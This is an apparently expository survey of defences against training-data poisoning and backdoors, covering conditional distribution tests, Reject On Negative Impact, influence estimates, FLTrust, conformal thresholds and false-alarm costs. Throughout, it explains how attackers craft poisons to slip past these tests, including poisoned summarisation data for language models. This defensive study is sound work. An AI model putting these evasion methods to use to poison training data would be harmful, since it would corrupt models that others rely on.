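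The last test measures only how strongly the word and the label are linked, and ignores how common each is. Here the reference set shows no link, but if it did, the defender would compare the strength of the link in the two sets. This test also misses some attacks, although it looks like the best of the four. For example, if an attacker relabels a tenth of all spam as ham regardless of content, the word and the label stay unrelated and the test gives zero.

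A test of P(y given x) also misses an attack that changes only which content appears in the batch. The associative poisoning of face photographs is such an attack if both linked features are part of the content and neither is the label.

### Testing labels given content when no two examples match

When the content is a single word, the defender can compare the labels of emails that have the same content, but photographs offer no such pairs. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that if a test keeps its false-positive rate at 5% or less for every pair of continuous distributions with the same P(y given x), its power is at most 5% against any difference. Such a test does no better than raising alarms at random.

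The theorem covers labels that are also continuous, but class labels cause trouble too. If no photograph in the batch is identical to one in the reference, a sufficiently erratic labelling rule could produce both sets of labels by assigning "dog" to one photograph and "cat" to a nearly identical one. To detect poisoned labels, the defender must therefore assume that similar content has similar label probabilities. Neighbour votes and class centres rely on the same kind of assumption.

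Lee and colleagues offer two ways to build a test once the defender accepts some such assumption. One adds a variable that records whether each example came from the reference set or the batch, and tests whether this variable still helps to predict the label when the content is known. The defender can then use existing tests of conditional independence. Those tests treat each example's source as random, but a defender usually fixes the sizes of the two sets in advance, so the method first drops a few examples to make the sizes vary as they would in random draws.

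Some independence tests would miss the poisoning in the invoice batch. The Generalized Covariance Measure, which Lee and colleagues mention, predicts both the label and the source from the content, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. Among the "invoice" emails, spam is 25 percentage points less common in the batch than in the reference. Among the other emails, which are four times as numerous, it is 6.25 points more common. These differences cancel out exactly, so the measure is zero. By keeping the spam total fixed, the attacker would have passed this test without trying to. A test that compares each kind of content separately avoids this problem.

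The other approach reweights the reference set so that its content matches the batch, then runs a standard two-sample test such as MMD. In the honest batch with more invoices, "invoice" emails make up 40% instead of 20%, so each reference email with the word gets a weight of 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each of the others gets 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The reweighted reference counts are 200, 200, 300 and 300, the same as in the batch, so the test raises no alarm. For the poisoned batch, all the weights are 1, so the gap remains.

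The weights must be estimated from the data, which is difficult when the content has hundreds of dimensions. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) notes that such tests may work less well when the weights are poorly estimated, and that kernel tests without weights usually compare examples with similar content instead. Neither approach works for content that appears in only one of the sets. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) therefore requires both sets to cover the same range of content. If a batch contains a kind of photograph that the reference set lacks, a person has to review it.

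### A statistical test designed for poisoned data

The work by Gao and colleagues and *USAD* concern altered inputs to trained models. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) designed a test for poisoned training data, but it judges each input separately instead of giving one answer for the whole batch. The test uses one model trained on known clean data and another trained on the suspect data. For each possible label of an input, it computes a p-value from each model, which is the share of examples that fit their own labels no better than the input fits that label. The test flags the input if no label has a p-value above a cut-off in both models.

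Suppose the clean model gives a photograph p-values of 0.60 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat", while the suspect model gives 0.03 and 0.70. At a cut-off of 5%, the clean model accepts only "dog" and the suspect model only "cat", so the test flags the photograph. If the two datasets were independent and had nothing wrong with them, the test would flag at most 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of inputs.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective attack is always detectable, but much of the guarantee comes from their definition of "effective". They count an attack as effective on an input if the suspect model accepts only the attacker's label and the clean model rejects that label, which is the same disagreement the test is designed to detect.

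The researchers used the full training set before poisoning as their clean data, a far larger reference than most defenders have. They ran the test on 500 clean images and 500 that contained the trigger. On traffic signs, its miss rate for poisoned images was 1.2 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's, but its false alarm rate was 0.4 points lower. On CIFAR-10, both rates were slightly lower than the earlier method's. The test can't reveal the backdoor unless the defender has images that contain the trigger.

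### Data built to pass the test

The calculations so far assume that the attacker isn't trying to pass the test. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, show how easily a standard test can fail when the attacker does try. They use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every number in one set with every number in the other and counts how often the number from the first set is larger. If the two sets come from the same distribution, this happens about half the time. A defender could apply the test to the centre margins of a batch and a reference.

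Cheng and colleagues compared a million numbers drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, with a million numbers that were each either −15 or 15. Almost every number in the first set is between −15 and 15, so it is larger than about half of the numbers in the second set. The test gave a p-value of 0.99, although the two sets are very different.

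This p-value is partly due to luck. Each number in the second set was randomly chosen to be −15 or 15, so the two values didn't occur exactly equally often. About 11% of sets made this way would fail the test at the 5% cut-off. But an attacker can use equal numbers of each value, so that the set always passes.

The Mann-Whitney test can miss a difference even when nobody is trying to hide it. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's comparison, it was the worst test at distinguishing a Gaussian distribution from one with the same centre but a different shape. A test that compares the full distributions would easily detect the two-point set.

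More general tests are harder to fool, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fooled them in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*. They took pairs of image sets from different distributions, with 500 test images from CIFAR-10, and changed each pixel in one set by at most 3% of its range so that the tests would miss the difference. The power of MMD with a trained kernel fell from 1.00 to 0.19. Running six different tests and raising an alarm if any of them found a difference worked better, but the power still fell to 0.43.

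Xu and colleagues then trained a kernel on such altered images, and it kept a power of 0.91 on CIFAR-10. But on a set of particle-physics measurements, the same method had a power of only 0.53 without an attack and 0.23 with one. They didn't test whether the altered images would still work as poisons.

Gao and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They altered images both to mislead a classifier and to lower their test's signal, but the test still detected them. Only 61% of the images misled the classifier, compared with 100% when that was the only aim. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues gave the attacker all the details of the tests, including the kernel. Gao and colleagues' test tunes its kernel on part of the incoming data, so the final kernel isn't set until the attacker has finished.

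### Keeping part of the test secret

Cheng and colleagues solve this by transforming the data in a way that the attacker can't predict. Before each test, the defender draws a random polynomial R, such as x² or x⁴ − x³ + 1, to use as a secret key. The defender then applies R to every number in both sets and runs Mann-Whitney on the results.

Suppose the reference is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and every number in the batch is either −3 or 3. If R is x², all the batch numbers become 9, which is larger than 99.7% of the squared reference numbers, and the test easily detects the difference. If R is x³, they become −27 and 27, which are still at opposite extremes, and the test misses them. An attacker who doesn't know R can't balance the batch for every polynomial the defender might draw.

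Cheng and colleagues used nine polynomials of up to degree 4 to avoid depending on one draw. They combined the nine p-values with Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value into a number of standard deviations and divides their sum by √9. They tried batches at ±3, ±2, ±1 and ±0.5, with 50 numbers in each set, and ran each test 1,000 times. The combined p-values stayed close to zero for the poisoned batches, while honest batches didn't seem much affected.

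Stouffer's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but here all nine come from the same data. A defender would do better to set the cut-off by running the whole procedure, with the same nine polynomials, on random splits of clean data.

Cheng and colleagues point out a weakness when the attacker's numbers are very far from the centre. A polynomial of odd degree then leaves them at opposite extremes, so a single polynomial gives either a very high or a very low p-value. Under their rules for drawing polynomials, about 23% have an odd degree. All nine polynomials would have odd degrees only about twice in a million draws, so the weakness matters mainly for a defender who uses one or two.

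They also warn that the secret may leak. An attacker who can repeatedly submit data and watch how the model changes can learn which poisons got through. Drawing new polynomials for every test makes this harder, but the attacker may still learn which kinds of poison tend to pass.

The experiment was also much easier than checking real training data, because each example was a single number without a label and every number in the poisoned set came from the attacker. When only 1% of a batch is poisoned, the clean 99% dominates the comparison whichever polynomial is used. Secrecy also doesn't help if the batch has the same distribution as the reference, because identical distributions remain identical after any transformation.

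## Judging a batch by what it does to a trained model

To check whether a batch is harmful, the defender can train one model with it and another without it, then compare their accuracy on a trusted evaluation set of clean labelled examples that neither model trained on. If the model trained with the batch is noticeably less accurate, the defender leaves the batch out. This is a more direct check for harm than a distribution test, which can only show that the batch differs from the trusted reference.

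### Reject On Negative Impact

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed this check for SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. The check was meant to stop the dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The emails are spam, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. But the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. When these emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter became useless.

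The defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email as follows:

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing pool as a training set, and another 50 as an evaluation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more of the 50 emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and average the results.
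5. Reject the new email if the average damage is too large.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack email made the filter classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate emails correctly, on average. The drop for the most damaging ordinary spam email was 4.4, so any cut-off between 4.4 and 6.8 would have separated all the attack emails from the ordinary spam.

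Only about half of the 50 evaluation emails were legitimate, so adding one harmless spam email to the training set could make the filter stop recognizing more than a sixth of them as legitimate. The effect is this large because the training set is so small. Adding one email to a training set of 10,000 would hardly change the filter, whether or not the email was an attack.

A defender doesn't know in advance how large an effect separates attack emails from ordinary ones. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, therefore ran the same test on 50 calibration emails from the existing pool. They rejected a new email if its effect on either legitimate mail or spam was more than three standard deviations worse than the calibration median. With training and evaluation sets of 100 emails each, this caught every dictionary email but also rejected 2.8% of ordinary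 legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. If the effects followed a bell curve, the test would reject about 0.3% of ordinary emails at most, so harmless emails seem to have large effects more often than a bell curve predicts.

The test made training about a hundred times slower. Barreno and colleagues warn that it may also reject a new kind of spam that a user has labelled correctly, because the new spam may resemble legitimate mail more than old spam. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) calls it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without causing the defender to reject unusual clean data. A large enough trusted set would solve the problem, but then the defender could train on that set alone.

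### How small a drop is visible

Suppose the evaluation set has 1,000 examples and the model classifies 90% of them correctly. The standard error of this figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the defender tests the two models on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. In 5% of such tests, harmless data would appear to lower accuracy by at least 2.2 points, so the defender would usually miss a real drop of one point.

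Testing both models on the same 1,000 examples removes much of this noise, because only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. Suppose the model trained with the suspect batch gets 15 examples wrong that the other gets right, and 5 right that the other gets wrong, so its accuracy is one point lower. If the batch were harmless, each of these 20 examples would be equally likely to favor either model, and 15 or more would favor the other model only about 2% of the time. But if there were 100 such examples, split 55 to 45, a drop of at least one point would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

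Two models can also differ because training is random. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) compared defences for models that detect network intrusions. With three random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), one defence seemed significantly better than another at stopping a backdoor on one dataset. With six seeds, the difference was no longer significant. A defender who trains each model only once can easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the data.

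### Testing a whole source at once

Poisoned examples often come from a few sources, such as one user account or one hacked sensor. Removing all the data from a source changes the model more than removing one example, so the effect is easier to detect. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) groups the untrusted data by source and trains a model with and without each group. If the model trained without a group does better on the trusted set, that group is removed permanently before the next one is tested. The method requires a record of each example's source that the attacker can't forge, and assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources.

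It also needs far fewer models. With ten sensors that each supply 100 examples, the defender makes ten comparisons, whereas RONI would require at least 1,000.

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices whose data was either all clean or all poisoned. The table gives the final model's accuracy when each device supplied 50 examples.

| Poisoned devices | No defence | RONI | Testing by device | All poisons removed |
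|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |

Testing by device worked much better than RONI when several devices were poisoned, but with 10% poisoned it was worse than no defence, probably because it leaves no margin for chance. The method removes a device if the model does even slightly better without it, which will often be true of an unpoisoned device, and each mistake discards a lot of good data.

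In a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, the same team added a calibration step. They measured 20 times how much accuracy changed when they added or removed a group of trusted examples of the same size. They removed a source only if leaving it out improved accuracy by more than one standard deviation above the average change in these trials. This is still a loose rule, since about 16% of honest sources would exceed the threshold if the changes followed a bell curve.

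A version of the method works without a trusted set. The defender splits each source's data between training and evaluation, and leaves a source out of both parts when testing it, because otherwise the source could influence its own test. Baracaldo and colleagues show this with a simulation in which the correct label changes at 0 and the poisons moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the poisons from the training data moved the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the poisons in the evaluation data now counted as errors. When they also removed the source's evaluation data, the corrected model scored 93%.

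Two sources can still protect each other. In another simulation, source A moved the boundary, and source B supplied evaluation examples that looked correct only when the boundary was in the wrong place. Removing A lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A looked honest. B's data was still detectable, and the proposed fix is to recheck the other sources whenever one fails. In a test on handwritten digits without a trusted set, the method improved the final model only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned.

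### Estimating the effect without retraining

Even one extra training run per source is expensive for a large model. Influence estimates use gradients to predict what retraining would show. A training step on example i changes the parameters by −η × gᵢ, where gᵢ is the example's gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If gₑ is the gradient of an evaluation example e, the loss on e changes by approximately

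−η × (gᵢ · gₑ)

For example, if the gradients are (3, −1) and (−2, 1), their product is −7. With η at 0.01, training on i raises the loss on e by about 0.07. The TracIn method adds up such products at several points during training. Influence functions use only the finished model and estimate the effect of giving example i more weight as −gₑ · H⁻¹gᵢ, where H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the model's parameters. For a big model, H is too large to invert, so practical methods approximate it.

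Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, use one of these approximations to protect models that summarise documents. Their attacks pair real documents with altered summaries, for example by making a positive document's summary negative. They train a model on the suspect data and measure each pair's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. They then check the most influential pairs for signs of tampering, such as reversed sentiment or toxic language. Precision was 85% to 92%, and estimating influence for models with 400 million parameters took under an hour on one graphics processor. The attacks were designed to preserve the usual score for summaries, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so comparing that score before and after training could easily have missed them.

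Influence estimates can overlook poisons that the model has already learned well, because their gradients are small. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, correct for this by rescaling the gradients, much as Li and colleagues did to find wrong labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this by mixing 150 images of handwritten digits with 10,000 photographs and looking for the training examples that most influenced the model's predictions for other digits. Rescaling increased the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by up to 25 times.

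This weakness also makes one of Thota and Nilizadeh's suggestions risky. They propose that a defender without clean validation data could build a validation set from low-influence examples, but some of those may be poisons the model has already learned.

The influence of individual examples can also be a poor guide to their combined effect. In one comparison in *TraceGuard*, the measures the filter uses to pick out poisons correlated only weakly with estimated influence (−0.05 to 0.26). Yet deleting the examples the filter selected suppressed the attack almost as well as deleting every poison.

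Contamination of the trusted set may harm this method less than it harmed the frequency detector, which a single poisoned image crippled. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a related kind of detector on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor's trigger, one version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 and another's from 0.997 to 0.878.

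### Comparing gradients with trusted data

A still cheaper check is whether the suspect data would move the model in the same direction as trusted data. FLTrust does this for the updates that participants in federated learning send instead of their data. In each round, the server trains a copy of the model on its trusted set and records the change in parameters, Δ₀. It gives participant k, whose change is Δₖ, the trust score

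sₖ = max(0, cosine similarity of Δₖ and Δ₀)

The server then rescales every participant's change to the length of Δ₀ and averages the changes, weighted by their trust scores. A defender with ordinary training data could compare a batch's gradient with a trusted gradient in the same way.

The comparison becomes less sensitive as the share of poisons falls. Suppose the average gradient is (1, 0) for clean examples and (0, 2) for poisons. A batch with 20% poisons has a gradient of (0.8, 0.4), whose cosine similarity to the clean gradient is 0.89. With 1% poisons, the similarity is 0.9998, and ordinary variation between batches would hide the difference.

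*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust on a sketch classifier with ten simulated participants and 1,000 trusted images. Malicious participants added a trigger to 20% of their training images and relabelled those images as "donut".

| Malicious participants | Attack success without defence | Attack success with FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

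FLTrust reduced the weight of malicious participants and limited the size of their changes, but it never excluded one completely. Most of their data was still clean, so they still received average trust scores of 0.16 to 0.29 across the attacks, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for honest participants. With five malicious participants, the attack success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped.

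Tusar and Sazid had less success with the same defence. In their main test, two of ten participants planted a backdoor and also reversed their updates to damage the model's overall performance. FLTrust repaired much of that damage, raising the average F1 across classes from 0.30 to 0.63, but lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 95% to 93%. In a separate test, FLTrust reduced the success rate of a weak trigger from 40% to 23%, but attacks with stronger triggers nearly always succeeded. *Federated Art Chase* gave the attacker a harder task, because participants could train only the model's last layer.

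*SpectralKrum* (2025) argues that the server in a federated system often has no labelled data, and that collecting some would undermine the privacy that motivates federated training. *GradSentry* (2026) filters language-model training data by a property of each example's own gradient, so it needs no trusted gradient. On one entirely clean dataset, it wrongly flagged 10.6% of the examples.

### Attacks that leave ordinary accuracy unchanged

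RONI failed against the second attack that Nelson and colleagues tested. In this focused attack, a company that wants to block a competitor's bid sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. The filter then blocks the bid but still handles most other mail correctly. The evaluation emails don't include the future bid, so they show little or no damage.

In tests by Barreno and colleagues, their calibrated version caught 7% of the emails in this attack when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In the second case, only 21% of the target emails got through as legitimate mail, even with the defence.

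Larger evaluation sets don't solve this problem. If an attack changes the model's answer for one input, accuracy on a set of 1,000 examples that includes it falls by at most 0.1 points. A backdoor may cause no drop at all on inputs without its trigger. In *Federated Art Chase*, with no defense in place, backdoors with success rates of 21.9% and 31.3% lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.30 and 0.54 points. Drops of that size are hard to distinguish from chance with a single training run.

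The defender can instead measure the effect on the attacker's target. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes tRONI, a version of RONI that does this. But the defender has to know the target, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out. Even then, tRONI tests examples one at a time, so it may miss poisons that have little effect individually but change the prediction together. Testing all the examples from a source together would help only if enough of the poisons came from that source.

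Tusar and Sazid measured how much knowing the attacker's trigger helps a server defend against a backdoor. Their defence scores each participant by how closely its model's behaviour matches that of a trusted model on clean data. In one test, the backdoor still succeeded 49% of the time. When they let the server add the exact trigger to its trusted examples and penalise models that changed their answers, the success rate fell to 12%.

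Hammoudeh and Lowd search for the attacker's target without knowing it in advance. For each input the defender is worried about, they estimate how much every training example influences the model's prediction. Predictions for most inputs depend weakly on many examples, but the prediction for a target depends unusually strongly on a small group, which is probably the poison. The method needs no clean validation data and often found every poisoned example without flagging a clean one. However, the defender has to include the target among the inputs examined, which for a backdoor means having an input that already contains the trigger.

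## Thresholds, false alarms and what they cost

Every score and test described so far needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more poisoned examples but also flags more clean ones. The defender can use a trusted reference set to see how high clean examples usually score, and so choose a false-positive rate in advance. Even if that rate sounds low, most of the flagged examples may be clean.

### Setting a threshold from clean references

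The simplest method ranks a new example among n scored references. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of references that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and the filter flags the example if p is at most α, the chosen false-positive rate. If 9 of 999 references score at least as high as a new photograph, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. A clean photograph from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This works for any score, provided the defender didn't use these references to build it.

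Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds only on average over the reference sets a defender might draw. With 99 references and α at 1%, the filter flags any example that scores above all 99. The false-positive rate then averages 1%, but about 14% of reference sets give a rate above 2%, because those sets contain no very high scores.

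Larger reference sets give more dependable thresholds. When Dey and Islam set thresholds with 1,000 trusted images, the actual false-positive rates, calculated from their counts, were 4.1% to 5.2% for a target of 5%, and 1.5% to 2.0% for a target of 2%. On the dog-to-cat attack, lowering the target from 5% to 2% reduced the share of poisons caught from 92.2% to 74.4% for the centre margin, and from 81.9% to 38.8% for neighbour disagreement.

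Bates and colleagues also offer p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of reference sets rather than only on average. With 1,000 references, this adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%, so the filter flags fewer examples and misses more poisoned ones.

With n references, a p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 3.2% for 30 references. SCR has only 30 per class but still sets its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, by assuming that the reference scores follow a bell curve. Its actual false-alarm rate in an attacked class was much higher, about a fifth on CIFAR-10 if SCR removed images only from that class.

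Poisons hidden in the reference set also distort the threshold, usually by making it too high, as Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) show in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are poisons that score above every clean example, and α is 2%. The 20 highest scores all belong to poisons, so the filter flags only about 39% of new poisons and no clean examples.

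The defender might try to fix this by deleting the 50 highest-scoring reference examples without checking them. If the reference set was clean, this removes its most unusual examples and raises the false-positive rate from 2% to about 6.9%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having a person inspect the highest-scoring examples and deleting only confirmed outliers. Their analysis assumes that outliers tend to score higher than clean examples, which an attacker may be able to prevent.

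### When poisons are rare

Suppose a filter with SCR's average rates on CIFAR-10, a true-positive rate of 99.71% and a false-positive rate of 1.96%, checks 50,000 images.

| Poisons among 50,000 images | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,986 | 882 | 85% |
| 500 | 499 | 970 | 34% |
| 50 | 50 | 979 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 980 | 0% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer poisons to find, while the number of clean images stays almost the same. If π is the share of poisons, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, then

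precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

For at least half the flagged images to be poisons, the false alarm rate F can be at most about 1% if the training set contains 500 poisons, and 0.1% if it contains 50. A ranking threshold needs at least 999 trusted reference images to reach 0.1%. Setting a separate threshold for each of ten classes would therefore require 9,990 trusted images, about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

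The table simplifies what SCR does. SCR's false-positive rate depends on the attack, and with 500 poisons in the dataset, its precision would be between 22% and 64%, based on the figures Yang and colleagues report. The table's last row doesn't apply to SCR, because SCR's class screening kept it from deleting anything when there was no poison. But with only 50 poisons, the attacked class might not stand out, and SCR would then miss them all.

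Instead of fixing the false-positive rate, a defender can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean examples among those flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m examples and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / m, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate.
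3. Flag the first k examples.

The cut-off adapts to the number of suspicious examples. With 50,000 images and q at 10%, flagging 500 images requires p-values of at most 0.1%, and flagging 50 requires p-values of at most 0.01%. P-values that small require almost 10,000 reference images. With 30 reference images, the procedure flags nothing unless more than 16,000 images score above every reference image.

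All these p-values come from the same references, so they aren't independent, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the references happen to score low, every new example looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate despite this dependence, though again only on average over reference sets.

### Testing many batches

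The same problem affects tests on whole batches. If a defender tests 1,000 clean batches at the 5% level, about 50 will raise false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% per batch. The chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 is then at most 5%.

The earlier chi-square test on invoice emails, with 1,000 emails per batch and exact reference frequencies, shows how much this weakens detection. The cut-off rises from 7.81 to about 22.6, and the chance of catching an attacker who changes 42 labels in a batch falls from 80% to 12%. The attacker would have to change about 68 labels for that chance to return to 80%.

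Suppose 50 of the 1,000 batches each contain 42 changed labels, and the other 950 are clean. The expected results are:

| Correction | Poisoned batches caught, of 50 | Clean batches flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5% per batch | 40 | 48 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 20% | 27 | 6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 5% | 15 | 1 |
| Bonferroni, 5% overall | 6 | 0 |

Benjamini-Hochberg is a good compromise if the defender can tolerate a few false alarms, but it needs all the p-values at once, and batches usually arrive one at a time. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for this situation. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides a fixed error budget among all future tests, so later tests become increasingly strict. Alpha-investing also uses part of an initial budget on each test, but every alarm adds some back.

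Robertson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests at the 5% level. Without a correction, up to 65% of the alarms were false, with the worst case when only 1% of the tests had a real effect. Alpha-spending kept false alarms under control but found fewer than 20% of the real effects. An investing method called LORD++ found many more, except when real effects were very rare, as poisoned batches may well be. LORD++ also requires stronger evidence with every test until its first alarm, so an attacker who waits through a long run of clean batches is less likely to be caught.

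When a defender checks every batch against the same reference set, false alarms occur together. Bates and colleagues analyse Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of all the examples in a batch into one test. If the batch is three times as large as the reference set, the test raises false alarms on 20.5% of clean batches instead of 5%. For the worst tenth of reference sets, the rate is at least about 72%. A defender with such a reference set would see most clean batches fail and might conclude that the data had been poisoned.

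### What deletion costs

Dey and Islam compared filters by counting how many clean images each must delete to catch 90% of the 1,500 flipped labels in CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed centre margin, frozen features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reached 90% |
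| Training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

The last four filters all use a model trained on the poisoned labels. SPECTRE, activation clustering and spectral signatures also have to delete the same share of every class, because they don't identify which class the attacker targeted. On dog-to-cat, SPECTRE caught only 84.9% of the poisons after deleting half the dataset. When Dey and Islam gave it the target class, it caught 82.8% and deleted 1,739 clean images, which is roughly competitive with the centre margin.

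The 90% mark is useful for comparing filters, but a defender can't aim for it without knowing which images are poisons. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the lost images matter for accuracy. On truck-to-deer, a model trained after SPECTRE had deleted 10,000 images was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.2% after the centre margin had deleted 2,981. A model trained on correct labels reached 92.6%. Deleting images therefore doesn't reduce average accuracy much, at least when 40,000 remain.

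Two filters can stop an attack equally well while deleting very different amounts of data. Han and colleagues tested SAGE and EPIc against gradient matching, a clean-label attack, with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. At one attack strength, both reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 5%. SAGE removed 897 images on average and EPIc removed 20,174.

| | SAGE | EPIc |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons removed, of 500 | 480 | 60 |
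| Clean images removed | 417 | 20,115 |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 89.9% | 87.9% |

A 5% success rate here means one of 20 attacks worked, so the two defences could differ more than this suggests. Both models were much less accurate than one trained without a defence (94.9%). Deleted data can't explain most of that drop for SAGE, because a neighbour vote removed only 225 images in the same test and accuracy still fell to 90.1%. The training settings may have differed.

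EPIc stopped nearly every attack even though it removed only 60 poisons. It deleted 40% of the dataset, and deleting the same share at random would have removed about 200. The number of poisons removed would therefore have been a very misleading measure of how well EPIc protected the model.

### Better detection scores and safer models

Dey and Islam tested this with five scores that all used the same frozen features. For each score, they used it to choose the same number of images to delete, 2,981 for truck-to-deer and 2,728 for dog-to-cat, and trained a new model on the rest.

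| Score | Truck to deer: AUPRC | Truck to deer: attack success | Dog to cat: AUPRC | Dog to cat: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.61 | 8.6% | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.63 | 11.4% | 0.42 | 56.9% |
| Centre margin | 0.97 | 0.4% | 0.67 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed centre margin | 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.73 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.58 | 51.3% | 0.35 | 67.3% |

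AUROC is the less reliable measure of how well a method protects against an attack. In the dog-to-cat attack, AUROC was slightly higher for confident learning than for the trimmed margin, but the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after confident learning as after the trimmed margin.

AUPRC better reflects how safe the trained model is, since both centre margins have much higher AUPRC and leave much safer models. On truck-to-deer, however, neighbour disagreement and confident learning have nearly the same AUPRC, but the attack succeeds six times as often after confident learning. Some flipped labels probably matter more to the backdoor than others, and neither measure accounts for this.

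Dey and Islam also cite smaller reversals. Neighbour similarity has a higher AUPRC than neighbour disagreement on both attacks but leaves a slightly less safe model. Trimming the centre margin likewise raises AUPRC on dog-to-cat but leaves a slightly less safe model. These gaps are only about three points. Attack success after trimming had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across training runs, so chance could explain at least the trimming result.

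Catching more poisoned examples doesn't always make an attack less successful. In a test where the attacker chose label flips to evade detection, one filter caught 45% of them and another caught 28%. The attack success rates were 22% and 24% respectively, too close to tell apart with three training runs each. Dey and Islam conclude that researchers should judge a filter by the model trained on the data it keeps. A defender can't measure the success of an unknown attack, but could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the data, filter the copy, train a model on what remains and test whether the backdoor still works.

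### Whose data the filter removes

An overall false-positive rate can hide a heavy loss for one group. Suppose a filter flags 2% of 49,500 clean images, or 990, and 500 of the clean images belong to a rare group. If the filter flags 300 of those 500, removing the flagged images deletes 60% of the rare group and 1.4% of the other clean images.

Scores that compare an example with its class flag whatever is unusual for that class, so they are likely to flag unusual but correctly labelled examples too. In the dog-to-cat test, about 92% of all images had a centre margin of exactly zero, meaning that their own class fitted best. The other 3,850 or so looked more like another class, and at most 1,500 of those were poisons. Catching 90% of the poisons with the trimmed version of the score meant deleting 2,082 clean images. Allowing for small differences between the two versions, the filter deleted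 most of the correctly labelled images that resembled another class, which a model needs to learn where one class ends and the next begins.

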